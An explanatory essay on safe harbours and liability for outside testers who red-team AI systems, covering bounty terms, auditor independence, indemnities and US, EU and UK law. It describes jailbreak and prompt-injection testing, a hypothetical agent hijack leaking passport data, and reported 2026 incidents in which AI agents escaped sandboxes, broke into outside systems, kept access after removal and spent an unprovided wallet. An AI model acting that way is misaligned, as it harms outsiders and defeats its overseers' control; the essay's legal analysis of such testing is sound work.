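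The case for making testers liable resembles the case for the usual exceptions to waivers. A firm that will never have to pay for an accident or a wrong conclusion has less reason to prevent it. If a rushed evaluation wrongly finds a model safe, customers may rely on it and suffer losses, while the evaluator keeps its fee.

On the other side, Brundage and colleagues argue that liability could deter the auditors society most needs. They define auditing as independent checks of a leading AI company's safety and security claims, using confidential information. Auditors are usually much smaller than AI companies, and a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn in fees, so they might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. For example, an auditor may fear that a company will sue over an honest report that lowered its share price.

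Auditors exposed to liability might also soften their findings. Brundage and colleagues link this risk more to money than to liability, since an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client. Ren and colleagues found similar pressure on an outsourced tester, whose boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Fear of a lawsuit could also lead to a milder report if the auditor worries that the company will sue, but an auditor who worries about being sued by customers relying on the report will be tempted to write a harsher one.

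Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to protect auditors' independence:

- payment should not depend on the results;
- lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they audit;
- people should wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it;
- an auditing firm should not rely on one client for a large part of its income.

The last rule may be hard to follow because there are so few leading AI companies. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditors may need a higher limit. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess.

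They recommend that governments and AI companies protect good-faith auditing from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided that auditors follow established best practice, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. The protection should still leave the developer or the auditor liable for harm within the scope of the audit. Companies could promise much of this by contract without waiting for legislation.

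Conditional protection partly addresses concerns about careless work, because an auditor who ignored best practice would lose the protection. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, so lawsuits wouldn't be the only penalty. But once a dispute began, an auditor might have to prove that it had met the conditions, and a small firm could struggle to pay its legal fees even if it succeeded.

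It may be best to treat an auditor's opinions and its technical precautions differently. An AI company's promise not to sue over honest findings removes a reason to soften them and does little to encourage carelessness. A promise to cover every loss from a badly isolated test would be riskier, because the auditor is often best placed to prevent the accident. The company could waive claims over the auditor's good-faith conclusions but leave the auditor responsible for failing to check whether the test network was connected to the internet.

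## When does a safe harbour protect the tester?

An auditor can ask for a promise not to sue before signing a contract, but most outside testers have no contract to negotiate and depend on whatever the company has promised everyone. Suppose Ruth uses an ordinary account to try to make an airline's customer service chatbot reveal other passengers' bookings. The airline's terms forbid customers to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. The wording of the airline's bounty page may determine whether it can sue her.

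### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne offers two standard versions of those sentences, and companies can adopt either or both. The Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, covers research on security flaws in conventional software. The AI Research Safe Harbor, introduced in January 2026, covers work such as probing a model's behaviour and getting past its safety measures. New programmes get the Gold Standard by default but must opt in to the AI version. Each has its own badge on a programme's page, so Ruth should look for the AI one.

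A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins by declaring good-faith AI research to be authorised, which matters because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns unauthorised access. If the airline has publicly authorised testing like Ruth's, it would struggle to persuade a court that her access was unauthorised.

The company also promises not to sue or report her, even if she bypassed technological measures that protect the system. The part about bypassing refers to the copyright law on technical locks. This protection may matter less for chatbots than it seems, because the US Copyright Office does not think jailbreak prompts alone break that law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

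The statement then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it. Without this exemption, the airline could accept that Ruth had not hacked anything and still accuse her of breach of contract. The exemption should also protect her account, since the airline would have little reason to punish her for breaking a rule it has lifted. But the statement doesn't expressly promise to keep accounts open or give her a right of appeal. If an automated filter suspends Ruth on Saturday night, she will have to email the airline, with no guarantee that anyone will read her message.

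The fourth promise concerns outsiders, and it is weaker than the support HackerOne announced in its press release. In the full statement, the company agrees only to take steps to make it known that the tester acted in good faith, if she asks and it has the information. If a passenger sued Ruth, she would still pay for her own lawyer and any damages.

Finally, the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Many businesses build their chatbots on a model rented from an AI laboratory. If Ruth defeats the laboratory's safeguards, the airline's promise does not bind the laboratory. It is also unclear whether a business "controls" a model that it rents. Similarly, a tester looking for a universal jailbreak who tries one prompt on five companies' models has this protection only from the companies that have adopted the statement.

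The promises also have a condition that Ruth could easily miss, which is that they apply to research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, they may not cover her if she tries for a weekend, finds nothing and reports nothing, although the opening declaration that good-faith research is authorised has no such condition. A short report of what she tried would be a simple precaution.

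Adopting the safe harbour doesn't widen a programme's scope either. The airline could display the AI badge while listing only its website as open to testing.

### What good faith means

HackerOne's full definition covers the tester's purpose, method and use of the results. Her purpose may be to investigate a flaw or an "unintended outcome", and she must use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer or more secure.

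The wording closely follows a definition that the US Department of Justice published in 2022 for security research, with two helpful changes. The Justice Department's definition, like the one in HackerOne's Gold Standard, requires the researcher to access a computer "solely" for testing or correcting a security flaw. The AI version drops "solely", so Ruth may also hope to earn a reward or write a paper. It also covers unintended outcomes that aren't security flaws, presumably including a chatbot giving worse advice to people with foreign names.

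A tester who wants money can therefore still be acting in good faith, but one who demands it before reporting a flaw may not be. HackerOne's examples of doubtful conduct include withholding findings unless the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data and copying a system to build a competing product. Ruth can submit her report and ask for the advertised bounty, but she can't tell the airline that she will keep the flaw to herself until it sends her $10,000.

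The part about method concerns how Ruth designed the test, which leaves some room for accidents. Suppose she books a flight under her own name on each of two accounts, tries to make the chatbot reveal one account's booking to the other, and sees a stranger's itinerary instead. If she stops, deletes it and tells the airline, she can still credibly claim that she acted in good faith. Collecting 500 itineraries to make the report more impressive would be much harder to defend.

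The part about results is narrow because it mentions only the system and its users. The artist whom Midjourney suspended was investigating whether its system copied existing work. That research would mainly help other artists, many of whom may never have used Midjourney. A company could argue that the definition excludes such research, along with research into whether a chatbot falsely accuses real people of crimes. Adding a phrase such as "or anyone the system may affect" would fix this.

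### Who decides whether the tester acted in good faith

HackerOne's guidance for companies sets out three rules for a strong safe harbour. First, protection should apply by default to all good-faith research that the tester discloses ethically. If it began only when she accepted terms, often on submitting a report, she couldn't be sure it covered the testing she had already done. Second, the organisation should not decide alone whether she acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. Third, the organisation must not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement.

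The last rule depends heavily on the second. HackerOne accepts that the safe harbour never applied if there is clear evidence of bad faith. A company with the sole power to decide could therefore get around the ban on retroactive withdrawal by declaring that Ruth had acted in bad faith all along.

These rules are in the guidance, though, not in the statement that companies adopt. The statement doesn't specify who decides, and neither document names an arbitrator, so a court would probably have to settle any disagreement between Ruth and the airline. Ruth could cite the guidance as evidence of how the industry understands the promise, but HackerOne adds that the guidance is not legal advice and that each company is responsible for its own programme. The three rules would be much more useful to her if they were in the statement.

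### How GitHub and IBM compare

GitHub's own policy breaks HackerOne's second rule. GitHub reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, although it counts asking first as a significant point in the researcher's favour.

But GitHub offers better protection against third parties. If a report affects another company's service, GitHub will pass on the details only after that company has promised in writing not to sue the researcher or contact the police. It won't reveal the researcher's name to the other company without her written permission. Like HackerOne's adopters, GitHub refuses to defend or indemnify researchers and will only make it known that they followed its policy. But a company that doesn't know who Ruth is will find it hard to sue her, so keeping her name private may protect her more than a supportive letter written after a lawsuit has begun.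 GitHub warns that a court could still order it to share information.

IBM (2025) does not claim sole power to judge good faith, and it waives any of its terms that conflict with its policy. But it restricts methods more tightly. Researchers may use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm that a flaw exists, and must then stop and notify IBM. This rule is sensible for an ordinary software flaw, which a single demonstration may prove, but it would suit a jailbreak less well because a model can refuse a prompt five times and comply on the sixth. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time, which a tester cannot show with one attempt.

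These promises also benefit companies. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws distinguish authorised access from a data breach that a company must report. A clear safe harbour may therefore mean the airline doesn't have to treat Ruth's weekend of testing as a breach.

### From a proposal to a standard

In an influential 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues argued for extending safe harbours to AI and asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive conflicting terms and not threaten or bring legal action. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended unfairly.

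The second commitment matters because a company can stop a project in seconds by closing an account, without going to court. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney suspended accounts without refunds, which quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it difficult to open new accounts.

In return, researchers would test only systems that were in scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The proposal covers any output that the usage policy prohibits, and the company would agree not to restrict research just because it went against the company's interests. Research like the artist's would fit this proposal more easily than it fits HackerOne's definition. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that a company should not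 be the sole judge of good faith.

They compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for researchers, early 2024 | Could users appeal against enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; extended in January 2024 to some research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No process found |
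| Meta | Security and privacy research on Llama 2, at its sole discretion | No process found |
| Cohere | No formal safe harbour, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported the results | No process found |
| Google | None found | No process found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI extended its promise after reading a draft of the paper, which suggests that outside pressure can work. The new wording was still ambiguous about which activities it protected. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research but received no reply.

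A year later, a larger group of 34 authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the 34-author paper provides legal language that companies can adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company, which would be useful for jailbreaks because they often work on several companies' models.

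Longpre and Appel also favour the researcher in their version of the safe harbour, under which a company should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that she broke its rules of engagement. Ruth would not have to prove her good faith at the outset. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, reject blanket immunity and expect people who claim protection to show that they deserve it. The difference could matter a great deal to a freelancer who kept poor notes. A log of prompts, with dates and reasons, would help a tester under either approach.

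HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbour follows. Within two years of the first paper, HackerOne had adopted most of the legal half of the original proposal. Less of the technical half has been adopted, since HackerOne's statement includes no appeals process or duty to reinstate accounts. Neither half addresses a fear mentioned in a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that an embarrassing finding about a company could keep a researcher from getting a job there later.

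### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise now

Stanford HAI concluded in a February 2025 brief that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but the brief drew on the same review of seven companies. Those policies have since changed, but the two laboratories with the most detailed public programmes still leave large gaps in protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated February 2025) covers technical flaws in its websites and other systems. It excludes "red-teaming" and "adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. It alone decides whether the research qualifies, but it generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows a list of rules.

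Some of those rules are demanding. The researcher must test for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic, so someone who is also writing a thesis may not strictly qualify. The researcher must also comply with all applicable laws, which is a little circular, since researchers want a safe harbour partly because nobody is sure how anti-hacking law applies to this work. Unlike HackerOne's statement, the policy doesn't declare the research authorised or exempt it from the company's other terms.

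Anthropic's policy is better on two other points. Researchers may freely report similar flaws to other companies. If Anthropic changes the policy, reports it has already received stay under the old version, which partly meets HackerOne's third rule.

If Ruth finds a jailbreak on an ordinary account, Anthropic wants to hear about it but has not promised in this policy not to act against her. The same is true of Anthropic's public bounty. An older programme on HackerOne, which Anthropic had closed to new reports by May 2026, was listed as having the Gold Standard safe harbour but had no entry for the AI safe harbour. Anthropic gives the clearest permission to look for jailbreaks to people it accepts into its separate jailbreak bounty.

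OpenAI's position has become harder to determine. In a July 2024 copy of its Bugcrowd page, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed its policy, an unusually broad promise for the time. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025), updated that November, welcomes good-faith hackers but contains no promise not to sue, and refers readers to the bounty page for the rules. When OpenAI announced its safety bounty in March 2026, it described which flaws it would pay for but did not mention legal protection.

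OpenAI may well have kept the old promise in its bounty rules. Ruth should read those rules on the day she starts and save a copy, because a two-year-old promise about "model issues" would be a poor defence if OpenAI had since removed it.

Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, writes that both companies have generally controlled outside research more tightly, for instance through tester networks that OpenAI selects itself. HackerOne's announcement of its AI safe harbour lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that had adopted the new statement.

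### The European code

OpenAI and Anthropic have made a broader promise in Europe by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

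That chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' testing or publications. This combines the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues had asked for. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

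- they do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
- they do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- they do not deliberately use their access to do things that would seriously endanger the public;
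- they do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others, although disclosure on an agreed timetable is not a threat;
- they follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The last condition also usefully limits the company. Its procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, by contrast, a researcher must wait for written notice and has no fixed date after which she may publish. IBM recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is public, which could be a long time if the fix is slow.

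The conditions concern what evaluators do, and three apply only to intentional acts, so an evaluator who accidentally crashes the model keeps her protection. The chapter does not give the company sole discretion to decide whether she met the conditions, but it doesn't appoint anyone else to decide.

Ruth may not benefit from any of this, because the promise appears to protect only evaluators to whom a company gives access, and each company publishes its own criteria for choosing them. Evaluators must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A freelancer who earns most of her income from one laboratory's bounties could fail that test. Companies need not give access to models that are similar to, or safer than, ones they have already assessed.

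In many cases, the chapter also requires outside evaluations before release, but the relevant appendix does not repeat the promise not to retaliate. Testers at that stage should ask for that promise in their contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement that lists the protected activities and when protection ends. It acknowledges that negotiating these terms would make agreements slower and more expensive.

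Another passage may give contracted testers some help. As an example of a healthy attitude to risk within a company, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes not retaliating, through legal action or otherwise, against people who use what they learned in their work for the company to warn the authorities about systemic risks. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information. This is only an example of good practice, so it is weaker than the promise to evaluators.

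An evaluator could find even that promise difficult to enforce. She is not a party to the code, so a court might not let her sue if a company broke it. She could complain to the EU's AI Office, and a company that relies on the code to show compliance would have good reason to avoid a complaint.

The table compares the main promises. "Not stated" means that the document does not deal with the point.

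| Promise | Work it covers | Who judges good faith or compliance | Protection against account closure | If an outsider sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, AI statement | Research on AI systems, including unintended behaviour | Not stated; guidance says not the company alone | Limited exemption from terms | Company confirms good faith, on request |
| GitHub | Security research under its bounty | GitHub alone | Limited exemption from site policies | GitHub confirms that the tester complied |
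| IBM | Security research | Not stated | Waiver of conflicting terms | IBM confirms that it authorised the work |
| Anthropic, disclosure policy | Technical flaws, not testing of models | Anthropic alone | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU code | Testing by independent external evaluators | Not stated | No technical retaliation | Not stated |

### Could bad actors pose as researchers?

Companies understandably worry that someone caught coaxing a model into writing malware could claim to have been doing safety research. Broader protection for research makes that excuse more useful.

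Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, which a company or court would review afterwards, not on what they called themselves. Someone who used the malware, or kept the flaw secret and sold it, would have broken the conditions and could not claim protection. The safe harbour would not change criminal law, and companies could still look for misuse, so on this view a criminal would gain nothing from it.

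This argument is convincing when applied to lawsuits. The threat of being sued for breaching a chatbot's terms of service is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, but it may well deter a student with no lawyer. A company therefore loses very little by promising not to sue people who report what they find.

The reply works less well for account suspensions. A company has to decide whether to suspend someone during testing, when a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a terrorist's. If it waits, the model may give out a recipe for a toxin, which the company can't take back. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty. They suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, so that when a filter flags an account, the company can check whether the prompts match the registered topic. Universities and non-profits could vouch for researchers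 and take responsibility for misuse. Anyone suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

Registration would probably stop most impostors, but it would also be hard on Ruth, who has no university to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues themselves complained that access too often depends on knowing people at the company. A non-profit that registered freelancers would help, if companies recognised it.

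The risk also varies with the subject. If someone posing as a researcher gets a chatbot to insult somebody, little harm is done, so a company can reasonably protect anyone who reports such a flaw. Detailed help with a biological weapon could do far more harm, and there it seems reasonable to vet people first, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their private programmes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that others might weigh the risk of misuse differently and that the question needed more empirical study. Companies could contribute by publishing how many accounts they suspend, how many of those users say they were doing research, and how often that is true.

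## Who can still sue or prosecute, whatever the waiver says?

A stranger whose data leaks during Ruth's test can still sue, because they never agreed to her waiver or the company's safe harbour. Prosecutors and regulators may take the company's permission into account, but they don't need its consent to act.

### A $200,000 claim

Suppose an online travel agency in California runs a bounty for ways to hijack the AI agent that answers its customers' emails. Ruth sends the agent hidden instructions to forward her own booking to her second email address. Instead, the agent sends the names and passport numbers of 400 travellers to everyone on a mailing list. The travellers claim $500 each, or $200,000 altogether.

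The travellers will probably sue the agency first. It held their data, let an AI agent email that data to anyone, and has far more money than Ruth. California's privacy law also lets residents claim a sum set by statute, originally $100 to $750 per person, from a larger business whose poor security exposes certain kinds of data. They don't have to prove how much they lost. Ruth isn't such a business, so the travellers would have to show that she was careless and caused them a loss.

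Federal courts are stricter about who may sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or serious criminals. The US Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. It did not let the rest sue, because their reports had stayed in the company's files. The travellers resemble the people who could sue, because their passport numbers reached strangers.

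The travellers never saw the bounty terms, but they accepted the agency's customer terms when they booked. If those terms require arbitration or cap the agency's liability, some travellers may find it easier to sue Ruth, whom the terms probably don't mention.

Suppose a court awards the full $200,000. It holds the agency 75% responsible for giving the agent too much freedom, and Ruth 25% responsible for testing the live system when the agency had offered her a practice copy. The agency has spent $60,000 on lawyers and Ruth has spent $40,000, so the total is $300,000. The figures in the table apply if each side owes the travellers only its own share, every promise covers the whole loss and everyone can pay.

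| Promises and insurance | Ruth pays | Agency pays | Agency's insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $210,000 | $0 |
| Agency promises to confirm that Ruth acted in good faith | $90,000 | $210,000 | $0 |
| Ruth indemnifies the agency | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agency indemnifies Ruth | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Agency has insurance but must pay the first $25,000 itself | $90,000 | $25,000 | $185,000 |
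| Agency has that insurance and Ruth indemnifies the agency | $300,000 | $0 | $0, after recovering $185,000 from Ruth |

An uncapped indemnity, like the one in Kaggle's 2021 rules, more than triples what Ruth owes but doesn't reduce what the agency owes the travellers. The agency must pay them and then recover the money from Ruth, and it won't recover much if her savings come to $30,000.

Ruth might avoid part of the indemnity. California courts generally don't apply a broadly worded indemnity to the other party's active carelessness unless the wording is explicit. If letting the agent email anyone counts as active carelessness, Ruth may not have to cover the agency's $150,000 share of the award. She may still owe its legal fees, because a promise to defend someone can apply before anyone has established fault. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the Supreme Court of California made a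 window manufacturer pay part of a housing developer's legal costs even though a jury had cleared the manufacturer of negligence. Testers therefore have reason to look for the word "defend" as well as "indemnify".

A promise like HackerOne's, to confirm that she acted in good faith, changes none of the figures, though it might persuade the travellers to drop their claim against her. An indemnity from the agency would help her much more, but it would probably cover her only if she had stayed within the bounty's scope, and the agency might argue that the live system was outside it.

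The agency's insurance does not protect Ruth. After paying the agency's claim, the insurer could take over the agency's rights (subrogation) and demand payment under Ruth's indemnity, unless her contract with the agency waived subrogation, as the bank's contract with Diebold did. The agency's safe harbour might also protect her, since the insurer gets no better rights than the agency had, but only if the safe harbour covers claims under the indemnity as well as lawsuits over hacking.

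Ruth could buy her own professional liability insurance. Many such policies exclude liability the customer takes on by contract, which could leave her to pay the $210,000 she owes under the indemnity. They also tend to exclude deliberate harm. Ruth meant to hijack the agent but not to expose anyone, and she and her insurer might disagree about which intention counts. Most of these policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so if she cancels when the bounty ends, she could have no cover for later claims.

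Companies have doubts about their own insurance cover. Erin Kenneally, who writes about cyber insurance, asked in 2025 whether a provider's policy would pay if customers sued over an AI agent's unauthorised access or destruction of data. Hinton returned to her question in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (2026), after Anthropic reported that its own agents had got into other people's systems.

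State law could also give the travellers more reason to sue Ruth. *Reducing Your Exposure* (Raghavan, 2026) explains that a growing number of American states protect organisations that maintain a qualifying cybersecurity programme. Depending on the state, the organisation may have a defence to some claims after a breach, face lower damages, or be protected from class actions. The travellers would have more reason to sue Ruth if the travel agency qualified for such a defence and she did not. These laws don't remove liability under a contract, though, so if the agency had promised to indemnify Ruth, it would still owe her the money.

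### Tests that reached strangers in 2026

The travel agency is fictional, but in 2026 AI agents got into several real organisations' systems. The cases below all happened while AI companies, or firms working with them, were testing models, and none came from a bounty or prize contest.

On 18 June, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent had to research public spending on medicines in Australia. A government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The website held no individual medical records, but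 the agent saw internal file names and unpublished statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

An Australian task force is considering whether anyone committed a crime. The investigation will also cover why the government's systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A court hearing a claim for damages might consider a similar question, since a victim's poor security can reduce the amount it recovers.

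In July, during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a powerful model that the company used only internally. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

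Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An injured outsider's lawyer could use that decision in court, because ignoring a warning is stronger evidence of carelessness than failing to foresee a problem.

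In another OpenAI test, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In a third case, a model changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after someone had undone the changes, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes both cases. The wallet's owner would have a fairly simple claim for the money spent, while the organisation might have to hire specialists just to find out what it had lost.

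Anthropic's incidents are closer to contracted red-teaming, because they happened during an outside partner's cybersecurity evaluations. Hinton describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 had to attack a fictional company. The instructions described an environment without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which would have limited the harm. If one had belonged to a hospital, both Anthropic and its partner might have faced a claim, and their contract would have settled only how they divided the cost.

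Testing can harm outsiders even without a break-in. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Government staff may have had to deal with them even if the agents bypassed no security.

We can't reliably estimate from these cases how often bounty testers will harm anyone. The OpenAI escape from isolation mainly involved an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, whereas most bounty testers attack products already on sale. Gray Swan's private arenas are closer to the OpenAI case because some of the models there have no guardrails.

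Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force, has rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. His statement is political and concerns developers, so it doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame between a developer and an outside tester. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. This suggests that a tester could hear about a claim long after finishing the work, so Ruth should keep her logs well beyond the end of a contest.

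### Hacking laws and prosecutors

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access. Other parts of the Act cover damage. Anyone who suffers a loss can also sue, but usually only if losses reach $5,000 within a year.

Suppose the hijacked agent had found a password in an old email and used it to log in to a hotel chain's reservation system. The travel agency had no power to authorise that login, so the hotel chain could sue Ruth or complain to the police, no matter how clearly the agency had permitted her to test its own agent.

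The US Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his job. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that depends on whether he entered a part of the computer that was off limits to him, not on his motive. On that reasoning, getting a chatbot to write a racist joke through its ordinary chat window is probably not hacking, but using it to obtain another user's files is much riskier. The Court did not decide whether written rules alone can put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed.

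AI agents make it harder to judge a person's intent. If an agent broke out of a sandbox that Ruth reasonably believed was secure, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intentionally accessed the hotel's computer. The case against her would be stronger if she watched the agent log in and let it continue because she wanted a more impressive report.

Seeking a reward could also increase the penalty. Obtaining information through unauthorised access can be a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony punishable by up to five years in prison if the offender acted for private financial gain. A prosecutor could argue that someone trying to win a $20,000 prize did so.

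In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. It also said that merely breaking a website's terms of service, such as by using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them, does not justify federal charges. This should reassure testers who have only broken a chatbot's usage policy.

But the policy is only guidance. It gives Ruth no right to have a charge dismissed, and the department can change it without asking Congress. State prosecutors have their own hacking laws and needn't follow it, and the hotel chain can still sue. The policy also limits its definition of research to security flaws, so it doesn't mention testing whether a recruitment chatbot discriminates against older applicants, though such work may be valuable. After the 2024 copyright ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that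 the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

A June 2026 executive order called for more criminal prosecutions over the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A careful tester isn't the obvious target, but the order gives Ruth another reason to keep a copy of the bounty's scope and a record of which systems she meant to attack.

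### Copyright law and banned accounts

The Copyright Office gave its view of jailbreak prompts in the 2024 ruling, when it considered whether AI researchers needed an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It also concluded that two other common techniques do not violate the section on their own: opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. Partly for that reason, the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption.

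Section 1201 already gives security researchers some protection, but without the refused exemption, it may not cover someone who breaks encryption to study a model's bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore considers the result only a partial success. Researchers can ask for an exemption again in the next round, which was due three years after the ruling. In the meantime, a company that proves a violation can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a script that bypassed a technical lock 100 times could cost the researcher at least $20,000.

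A technique that is legal under copyright law can still break other laws. Suppose a company bans Ruth and sends her a letter withdrawing all permission to use its website, and she opens another account. She may have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even though she hasn't broken section 1201. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeal court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it continued to use them after receiving such a letter.

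### When good intentions are no defence

The law often takes a tester's purpose into account. For example, American federal law prohibits people from sharing instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if they intend the instructions to be used in a violent crime or know that the recipient plans to commit one. If Ruth gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas and shows the answer only to the company, she has no such intention.

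Federal law prohibits knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. It has no general exception for people testing a model's safeguards. It offers a narrow defence to a person who possessed fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported them, and showed them to nobody except law enforcement. A tester who spent hours trying to generate such images would be very unlikely to qualify.

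The company's permission doesn't change this, because a company can't authorise a crime. Ruth could commit a further offence by attaching an illegal image to her bounty report. If a model unexpectedly produces one, she should stop and get legal advice before saving or sending anything.

Developers can test for the danger indirectly by checking separately whether a model will make adult pornography and whether it will make realistic pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. But this method can't show whether the safeguards would stop a determined user, which is what red-teaming normally tries to find out.

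British law also makes it a crime to create child sexual abuse images, including with AI. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise certain organisations to test whether models can produce them. It had in mind AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

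Such a scheme protects only the testers whom ministers have authorised. A freelancer who tested without authorisation would still be committing a crime, even if the results were useful. Before starting, a British tester should get written confirmation that the authorisation is in force and covers them personally, along with written instructions for storing and deleting anything the model produces.

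### New AI laws and older models abroad

American state laws on advanced AI have not filled these gaps. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states in August. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills don't make researchers liable, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced AI model.

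The bills instead require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. Most set the threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than Ruth's bounty work will cause. The bills may still affect her if she uses a commercial model to help her write an attack on the travel agency's agent. Disclose.io expects developers to respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, without checking whether the target has given permission.

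Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before any state had drafted a bill. Showing whether the laws have made a difference would require data on refusals from before and after them.

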